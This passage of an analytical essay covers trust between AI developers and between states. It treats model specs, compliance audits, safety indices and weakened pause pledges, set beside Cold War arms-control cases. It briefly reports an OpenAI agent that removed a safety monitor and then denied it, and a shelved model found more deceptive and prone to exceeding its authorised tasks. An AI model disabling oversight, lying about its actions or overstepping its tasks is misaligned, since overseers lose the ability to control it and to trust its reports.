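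Some of these choices are hard to explain as strategy, given the payoffs. In one version of the game without conditional trust, a user gained 4 points from adopting a safe system, 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one and nothing from refusing. Adopting was better whatever the others did, yet users played by GPT-4o tended to refuse when enforcement greatly reduced the regulator's payoff. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models combine the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training data, such as public doubts about AI, but they treat this as a hypothesis. A model may also have misread the payoffs.

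Two models can produce opposite answers to the same question, so researchers would have to show for each new game that a model plays as people do. Simulations are still useful for finding confusing instructions before an expensive experiment, or for suggesting which conditions to test on people. They are better evidence about AI agents than about people. Such evidence would matter if governments or companies let AI agents negotiate or monitor an agreement, though it would apply only to the models tested.

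### From strangers to governments and companies

Trusting is easier in the laboratory than in a race between states. In the Heidelberg experiment, investing was profitable if partners shared more than 40% of the time, and in the group with automatic information they shared 83% of the time. A truster whose partner kept the money lost 10 tokens, worth 30 euro cents, and could refuse to invest in the next round. In the earlier example of a race to superintelligence, the United States needed to be 90% sure of China before holding back, and being wrong could mean catastrophe. We therefore can't expect two thirds of governments to trust each other in such a race just because two thirds of students invest in the laboratory.

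In a trust game, also, only the sender depends on the other player, whereas both sides of a pause depend on each other at once. Students decide for themselves and with their own winnings, but an official has to justify decisions to superiors, and may prefer paying for an inspection that proves useless over relying on an unchecked promise that somebody later breaks. On the other hand, governments and large companies employ people specifically to check, so a fee that deters a student from checking might not deter them.

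How people respond to incentives is more likely to carry over to AI developers and states than how much they trust. Partners in Heidelberg cheated more once they expected fewer checks, and call-centre employees also cheated more when audits became rarer. A developer close to a decisive lead would have a far stronger reason to cheat. The decline in checking after a good start is therefore a warning for AI agreements, because a developer that intends to cheat can behave well while inspections are frequent and wait until they become rarer. Inspectors could keep checks random and frequent even after years of compliance, but the parties would then save less from trusting each other.

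## AI developers' published values and promises compared with their conduct

In the basic trust game, a sender knows nothing about the receiver. An AI developer's rivals know more, because the large developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. These developers have also made promises, some to governments, that outsiders can compare with the developers' later conduct.

### The values developers set out for their models

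In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its model Claude and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. Amanda Askell, one of its two lead authors, also co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies from which the trust threshold comes. The constitution relies mostly on character and judgement, but absolutely prohibits a few extreme actions, such as helping with biological weapons. When its aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means above all not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude should also refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

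OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, and reorganised it around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

- *Faithfulness to human intent*, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
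- *Harm minimization* means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences.
- *Honesty and transparency* mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- *Human agency* means helping people to understand their situation, make their own choices and carry them out.
- *Care* means taking account of the situation of anyone affected, keeping to the norms of the society or profession concerned, and doing reliable work.

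Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions before and after the reorganisation line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, despite the new headings. The red-line principles, which open with a commitment to human safety and human rights in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), are unchanged. The rule that models must control and report the side effects of their actions remains, but it has a lower rank and users can now override it. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI mostly gives its models rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

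Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on keeping humans in control and should guide the development of models from 2027. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), an article in THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no model to test against it.

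A rival could use these texts to judge how bad it would be to lose the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they would mind a rival's victory less. A government that believed Claude would refuse to help Anthropic seize power would have less reason to fear Anthropic winning. But Anthropic could retrain Claude, and the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company also has specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, and a rival state would probably worry most about specialised models built for an army or for secret research.

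The values a company gives its model can also differ from the company's own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. The Spec does contain a few promises about the company itself. For example, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, and to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. These promises are more relevant to trust in OpenAI than its models' values are, but they are harder to check than the models' behaviour because outsiders rarely see the instructions and training decisions involved.

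A government that wants a common standard may find the overlap between the texts more useful than any one of them. All three companies want their models to accept human correction and shutdown. Negotiators could start from that shared aim and ask each company to let the others test whether its models do.

### Testing a model against its text

Outsiders first need to know whether the company uses the published text at all. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025, before Anthropic had published anything of the kind. The document was not in the instructions given to the model at the start of a conversation, so the model had apparently absorbed it in training, which Askell soon confirmed. This is good evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on such a text, but Claude's ability to recite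 the text does not show that it follows it.

To test obedience, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, audited 16 models from six developers against published rules. Their method has four steps:

1. Split a company's text into separate statements, such as "be rationally optimistic".
2. Have a language model write situations that test each statement, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. Keep 20 prompts for each statement.
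3. Collect the answers of the model under test.
4. Have another model judge whether each answer complies.

In the main comparison, a model from the same company judged each model, on the grounds that a company's models should at least satisfy its own rules by its own standards. Anthropic's model complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Judges might favour their own company's models, but averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results. The developers have long since replaced these models, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

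The percentages do not show which company has the safest model. Each company's models were judged against its own rules, so a company that promised little could score well. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. And the judges sometimes read the rules too literally. OpenAI's rules at the time limited models to generic advice in an emergency, so judges marked down models that explained how to perform CPR.

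OpenAI released its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Scores ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking itself. A model that scores 89% fails about 66 prompts, but some of those failures are trivial. One prompt tests whether a model will write three haiku at a user's request when the developer has limited it to one per answer, and failing it counts as much as failing a prompt about a dangerous situation. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts cover simple everyday conversations and leave out attempts to trick the model and tasks in which it acts on its own.

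Those omissions matter because a model can behave well in conversation and badly as an agent. A week before OpenAI reorganised the Spec, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI's disclosure is some evidence of its candour, although the incident itself counts against the model's reliability.

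OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which it describes as a target that is usually zero to three months ahead of its current models. This makes it hard to call any single mismatch a broken promise. However, an outside auditor could record the mismatches on the day OpenAI publishes a new version of the Spec and run the same prompts on the newest model three months later. Failures that persisted through several such rounds would be evidence that OpenAI was not working towards the target.

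### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

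OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst at protecting *model weights*, the files of numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 67%.)

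The study measures disclosure, although it aims to measure compliance. A company scored a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any proof. A developer with excellent but secret defences against theft would therefore score zero on security. Publishing a description of those defences would raise its score without making it more trustworthy, and might help thieves.

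Some points were also very easy to get. Every company got one for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do because such reports also advertise the product. Every company got another for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because all of them had joined the same government consortium. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving a US government institute access to their models for testing.

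A company might also score high because it had promised to do what it was already doing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores help to predict what these companies will do when a promise suits them, but are much less useful for predicting whether they would keep a promise to hold back a profitable model.

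### Grading companies on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do and relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company on the areas in their field, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall grade is the average across the six areas. The table shows each company's overall grade, its grades in two of the areas, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire.

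| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
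| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F | No |

The index combines measures of disclosure, compliance and safety. Some indicators, such as models' results on safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents, measure safety almost directly, while others cover what a company has published or signed. The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for *existential safety*, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. A rival deciding whether to pause would care more about existential safety, but the overall grade weights both areas equally.

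Companies can therefore raise their grades fairly easily without becoming safer. If OpenAI's grade for information sharing rose from B− to B, its overall score would increase by about 0.05, enough to turn its C into a C+. Publishing the standing instructions it gives ChatGPT might be enough to do that. Answering the questionnaire is also an indicator, and the five companies that answered it hold the top five places. That might be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because the answers gave the experts more to credit. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence. Endorsing it would raise a company's score even if the company didn't mean it.

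The institute admits that it cannot independently check what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Outside audits could help. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much a rival could learn from the audits would depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, and on whether a developer can replace an auditor over unfavorable findings.

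### Scoring transparency alone

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers led from Stanford University score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The index does not assess safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

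Some of the fall may come from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, for a total of 13. The newcomers can't account for the whole fall. If the other nine companies had still averaged 58, all four newcomers would have had to score zero to bring the overall average down to 40. The averages don't show how much of the rest is due to stricter indicators and how much to greater secrecy.

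Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use of their models after release. Of these, computing power matters most for a pause, because limits on training would probably be defined in terms of it. A company could raise its score considerably by publishing details about its data and customers while keeping the size of its next training run secret. It could also disclose everything and still be reckless. IBM's score of 95 shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and so has fewer secrets to protect from rivals.

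### OpenAI's pledge to stop and assist

None of these scores measures how a company will act when keeping a promise would hurt its own interests. OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building *artificial general intelligence* before OpenAI did. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

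If rivals believed this pledge, it could do a lot to slow a race. A careful developer in the lead could take its time over safety without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival has good enough values, is careful enough and is close enough to success. Because the best overall safety grade in the industry is a C+, OpenAI could plausibly argue that no rival qualifies. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, which has that grade, and nobody outside OpenAI can show that this breaks the pledge.

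The pledge would be easier to rely on if OpenAI said who would decide whether its conditions had been met. OpenAI could, for example, agree to carry out the pledge once a panel of outside forecasters put a rival's chance of success within two years above 50% and independent auditors had approved the rival's safety measures. OpenAI might reasonably object that the panel could be wrong about the most important decision in the company's history. But a pledge that leaves every judgement to OpenAI gives a rival little reason to slow down.

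### Pause commitments and the problem of revision

AI companies have made specific promises to pause, and have since revised them. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. Other developers adopted safety frameworks with their own thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally by July 2026. The institute asks Anthropic to reverse the changes it made in version 3.0 of its policy. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI had moved in this direction by April 2025, when it wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

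The institute's reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" and argue that it has undermined safety frameworks generally. A promise to pause is useful to others only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can rewrite the promise as its models approach the threshold, a rival learns no more from it than from a statement that commits the company to nothing. Revision also makes a company's record look better than it is. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps eight and withdraws the other two before they fall due. It can truthfully claim that it has never broken a promise, even if those two were the only ones that would have held back a profitable model.

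Defenders of revision can reply that a company is still predictable if it announces its changes and gives reasons. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its Model Spec, writing that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also commits to publicly acknowledging any adjustment it makes because of a competitor. A company that silently kept an outdated promise might be harder to predict, since others would have to guess whether it would honour the promise under pressure.

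A promise to pause development if rivals do may be more believable than a promise to pause alone, since few rivals would expect a company to let others overtake it. In a trust dilemma, each side needs to know that if it pauses, the other will too. So a company could drop its unilateral pledge without becoming a worse partner in a joint pause.

This is a good defence of conditional promises in general, but a weaker one of these particular revisions. If every company waits for the others, none has to act first, and the institute notes that no company has committed to doing so in the recent calls for a slowdown. The condition can also be very hard to meet. If a developer's pause depends on eight competitors also pausing, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all eight pause is only 43%.

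A company that changed its commitments in response to evidence would presumably tighten some and loosen others. Companies have made parts of their frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind, for example, added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models. But all four companies moved towards weaker commitments on pausing, and the institute describes a similar retreat from earlier bans on military use. A forecaster who noticed this pattern would expect further weakening as models become more capable, which would make the companies more predictable but less worth depending on.

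Revising a promise would do less damage if the company gave advance notice. If a change took effect only six months after its announcement, and never for a model already in training, rivals would have time to respond before the company could act on it. Requiring an outside body to approve the change would be a stronger protection. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode and that governments have not yet put a durable alternative in place.

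### Holding back a model

Companies sometimes act on their safety standards even when it hurts them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

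OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is better evidence of its priorities than a published value, because the company gave up sales and its competitors faced no new rival product from it for a month or more. But this costly signal is only moderately informative, since a company that cared only about profit might also hold back an agent that deceives customers and exceeds its instructions. Suppose a developer that puts safety first would shelve such a model nine times in ten, and a purely commercial one six times in ten. An observer who had thought the two types equally likely should then raise the probability that OpenAI puts safety first from 0.5 to 0.6.

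Withholding the model was also a limited sacrifice, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that decides not to sell a model can still train its successor and use the shelved model internally, which could speed up research. A rival worried about a race would want to know about both. The decision would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had also stopped related training and let outsiders confirm it.

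Anthropic also kept to a stated limit when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract as a result, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a developer may not know whether a customer keeps to such limits. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A rival could believe that Anthropic is sincere about its red lines and still doubt that it can enforce them.

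### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The disagreement in November 2026 was about what Anthropic's values were. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

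Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

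Both accounts could be accurate. A company can train its models to accept oversight today while some of its staff expect, or hope, that people will give AI more authority later. Claude's constitution allows for this possibility. It says Anthropic expects to widen what AI may do on its own as trust in it grows, but it urges extreme caution about giving AI high-stakes power that nobody could take back, and says Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now. A rival can learn from this passage how Anthropic wants Claude to behave at present, but not what Anthropic would do after winning a race, which determines how much the rival has to fear from losing.

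The statements by Wang and Altman are no better as evidence of what Meta or OpenAI would do. A company gives up nothing by supporting human control in public, and both men had a commercial reason to make a competitor look dangerous. A government that wanted to know whether the companies really disagreed could ask each of them to list the decisions it would never let an AI system make without human approval, and to accept inspections that check its internal use of AI against that list.

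## Historical cases of trust between rival and allied states

States have a much longer record than AI companies, which have made safety promises for only a few years, and archives often show what state leaders privately thought of each other. The Cold War is a useful parallel to a race between AI powers because the United States and the Soviet Union each feared destruction by the other and still agreed to limit some of their most dangerous weapons.

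### The hotline and the joint nuclear tests

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which opened that August. It required almost no trust, since neither side gave up a weapon or opened a site to the other. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could watch where the aircraft went, so they could soon check his claim. A similar channel between AI developers could let one explain a suspicious event, such as its AI agent breaking into a rival's network by mistake.

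In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests before they trusted each other. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Seismologists can estimate its size from shock waves recorded far away, but the estimate depends on the rock at the test site. The American government preferred to put a cable in a hole beside the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan, so that both sides could compare the methods. They signed new verification rules in 1990,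 and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

The American and Soviet governments only had to agree on how to measure the next nuclear explosion, even if neither believed that the other had kept to the limit in the past. Private scientists had prepared the way in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. AI developers could likewise test a way of measuring training runs on a harmless run before they negotiate any limit. Deborah Larson's *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* similarly advises distrustful states to make a series of small agreements, each of which tests the other side's good faith without risking much.

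### Inspections and the bond between Reagan and Gorbachev

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan liked to describe the arrangement with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Inspectors could visit bases at short notice, and some lived beside a missile factory in the other country. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

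Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, object that the proverb treats trust and verification as separate things. American officials mostly saw inspections as a substitute for trust, so the less they trusted Moscow, the more inspections they wanted. Wheeler and colleagues argue that a government will let in a rival's inspectors only if it already expects the rival not to exploit the access. On their account, Mikhail Gorbachev's trust in Reagan came first:

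- In November 1985 the two men met in Geneva, where each pledged not to seek military superiority.
- In 1986 Gorbachev accepted on-site inspections of military activity at a conference in Stockholm on security in Europe. The Soviet General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB all opposed this.
- In October 1986, at Reykjavik, the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. They failed because Reagan would not give up his planned missile defence system, but Gorbachev told his ambassador afterwards that he could work with Reagan.
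- In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence as part of an INF deal, accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and offered to remove shorter-range missiles as well.

The opposition in Moscow is good evidence that Gorbachev's own officials thought he was taking a risk. The chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator at Stockholm of "state treason" for supporting inspections.

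The evidence that trust in Reagan led Gorbachev to take this risk is weaker. He accepted the Stockholm inspections after only one meeting with Reagan, and after the United States had rejected his plan for worldwide nuclear disarmament. The Chernobyl disaster had also just strengthened his belief that the two sides had to break with secrecy. Wheeler and colleagues leave open whether he would have accepted the inspections without the Geneva meeting. Their case relies heavily on memoirs, which can be misleading. For example, in 1996 Gorbachev recalled an April 1987 meeting with George Shultz, the American secretary of state, as a milestone. But he had accused the Americans of "extortion" during the meeting, and in his report to the Politburo at the time he complained that Shultz had brought nothing new.

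Gorbachev kept making concessions even when the United States gave little in return. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this to what they call *negative reciprocation*, in which a state neither matches a concession nor takes advantage of it. Shultz's legal adviser later said the administration had followed three rules, which were not to try to overthrow the Soviet system, to keep arms talks separate from most other disputes, and not to gloat over Soviet concessions. A developer that could not match a rival's pause might similarly promise not to recruit the rival's staff while the pause lasted.

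A leader may trust a counterpart's intentions but doubt the counterpart's ability to carry them out. By early 1987 Reagan's party had lost the Senate and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him, so Gorbachev had reason to worry about whether Reagan could deliver. India and Pakistan faced the same problem in 1999. In *Trusting Enemies*, a review of Wheeler's book of the same name, van de Wetering (2018) notes that the two prime ministers came to trust each other only at their third meeting. Within months of their summit in Lahore, Indian forces discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied positions in Indian-held Kargil. How much Pakistan's prime minister had known is still disputed. The head of an AI company may likewise be sincere but have little control over what the company's board or government does.

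Wheeler's theory also depends on leaders judging each other accurately when they meet. Van de Wetering objects that it does not explain when a leader will misjudge another, as Neville Chamberlain misjudged Adolf Hitler. She adds that George H. W. Bush trusted Gorbachev less than Reagan had, so a personal bond may not pass to a successor.

The INF inspections outlasted the leaders who agreed to them, continuing until 2001, when the period set by the treaty ended. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun developing a banned missile, probably by the mid-2000s, which Russia denied. The timing suggests that the inspections had helped ensure that both sides complied, though Russia's government and its relations with the West had also changed by then. In October 2018, as openDemocracy's *The crumbling architecture of arms control* recounts, President Donald Trump announced that the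 United States would leave the treaty.

### What changed American minds

Wheeler and colleagues mainly explain why Gorbachev made concessions. Kydd uses the reassurance model to explain why American leaders came to believe that Gorbachev wanted peace, arguing that he made concessions an expansionist would have refused. Kydd considers the INF Treaty the first important concession because the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe followed.

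Some American officials had begun to change their minds before the treaty, however, because of what Gorbachev did at home. In December 1986 he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, from internal exile. He also relaxed censorship and let more Soviet Jews emigrate. Jack Matlock, the leading Soviet expert on Reagan's staff, thought that the Soviet foreign minister's changed attitude to human rights did more than anything else to convince Shultz that the two had compatible goals.

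Domestic reforms can begin to build trust between rivals when there is too little of it for arms cuts. A state that disarms may suffer badly if its rival doesn't, but a state that wants a freer press to expose corruption benefits whatever its rival does. An AI developer could similarly start with reforms it would want anyway, such as letting its safety staff stop a training run. But such reforms reassure a rival only if they are connected with how the developer treats its competitors, and a company may listen carefully to its safety staff and still race its competitors. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, find some such connection for political leaders, whose choices at home affect what foreign observers expect of them.

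A rival explanation for the Soviet concessions emphasises interests. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left the Soviet Union little choice but to retreat. If so, the concessions reflected economic constraints more than Soviet intentions. Wheeler and colleagues agree that Gorbachev could hardly have won support for his policy if the economy had been healthy. But they argue that his closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have continued the confrontation under the same pressures. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, likewise argues that trust was an important part of the explanation. The comparison with Grishin and Romanov cannot be tested, but it makes it doubtful that economic weakness alone explains the concessions.

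Not all scholars accept that the two sides came to trust each other. In *The End of the Cold War*, a book chapter on 1985 to 1990, Sebastian Rosato examines the beliefs of decision makers on both sides and argues that they remained uncertain of each other's intentions. Keating and Ruzicka also conclude that the two states did not have a trusting relationship, even though they cooperated, talked of trust and accepted some vulnerability. Both states kept thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other as their largest hedge. The Cold War cases are therefore better evidence that rivals can cooperate with limited trust than that they can come to trust each other fully.

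*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) examines nine cases in which Soviet leaders tried to reassure the United States. It proposes that American policymakers believe such a signal when the leaders who send it risk their own political positions, and not just the state's resources. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections against his generals' wishes fits this idea. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who agreed to a pause over investors' objections would be more convincing than one who only paid for an expensive safety programme.

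### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it destroyed its stocks.

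The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

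The programme continued under Gorbachev while American inspectors were counting Soviet missiles. A government can therefore keep one agreement while breaking another, so its partners should be careful about extending trust from the first to the second. The most obvious difference between the two treaties is that only the INF Treaty had inspectors, though the military value of the weapons and the institutions responsible for them also differed.

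The lack of inspections also made it hard for the United States to prove that it had kept its word. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said he had long believed that the Americans were secretly running a programme of their own. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991. The United States had made a sacrifice by disarming, but this could not reassure people who did not believe it had disarmed. An AI developer that deleted a dangerous model in private would have the same problem.

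Inspections might not have exposed everything, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. But the British and American experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw enough to conclude that the work was offensive, even though their hosts obstructed them.

### The alliance between the United States and Japan

Keating and Ruzicka contrast the Cold War rivals with the United States and Japan, which fought each other until 1945 and became allies in 1951. They find that trust was developing between these two allies, because each gave up protections against the other or chose not to adopt them.

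Under the 1951 security treaty between the United States and Japan, Japan could not grant bases to any third power without American consent, which gave the United States a hedge against Japan changing sides. The revised treaty of 1960 dropped this clause. Since 1970 either country has been able to end the alliance with a year's notice, and neither has done so. Japan also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has relied on American nuclear weapons for its protection. But it has a large stock of plutonium from its civilian reactors, which some observers see as a hedge and Japan describes as fuel. Any count of hedges therefore depends on what the observer thinks the plutonium is for, and the same problem arises with AI developers' spare chips.

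Recent arguments about whether American allies are hedging run into the same difficulty. Liff (2026), in *The US-Japan Alliance under Trump 2.0*, writes that Washington now widely considers Japan its most important partner in Asia. Japan has meanwhile moved closer to Australia. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* (2026) acknowledges a growing consensus that most American allies are hedging, but argues that Australia and Japan are instead deepening their ties with the United States and each other to support the existing order. Better evidence would be whether Japan was making preparations it would need only if the United States abandoned it.

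The United States was also far stronger than Japan, occupied it until 1952 and has kept troops there since. Japan had few alternatives, so its early lack of hedges is weak evidence of trust. The American decision to drop the clause on bases is more informative, because the stronger party chose to give up a protection.

### Voice, protection and generalized trust

Hoffman asks how governments can risk leaving important decisions to others. He argues that they most fear domination by outsiders and defeat by political opponents at home. Agreements produce trusting relationships when they reduce both dangers, by guaranteeing each government a voice in joint decisions and offering concessions that satisfy its likely domestic opponents. He tests this on the founding of the United States, European integration and Middle Eastern talks about sharing water. In the American case, small states feared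 that large ones would outvote them, and the constitution gave every state two seats in the Senate.

Suppose three AI developers set up a joint safety board and give each member votes in proportion to its computing power: 60%, 25% and 15%. If a simple majority decides, the largest developer controls every decision, and the others have little reason to accept the board's rulings. If a decision also needs the support of two of the three developers, the largest must win over one of the others. The two smaller developers cannot outvote it, because together they have only 40%. No developer can use the board against another on its own, so none has to trust the others not to. Under Hoffman's theory, they might then let the board settle questions they would otherwise have settled in detailed rules.

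In *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012), Rathbun argues that trust can come before cooperation. He studied American debates about joining the League of Nations, the United Nations and NATO, and argues that politicians with more generalized trust were readier to make binding commitments to many states at once, before those states had proved themselves. Less trusting politicians wanted to keep the country's freedom of action. In 1949, for example, Senator Robert Taft opposed NATO and preferred to warn the Soviet Union without tying the United States to a permanent alliance.

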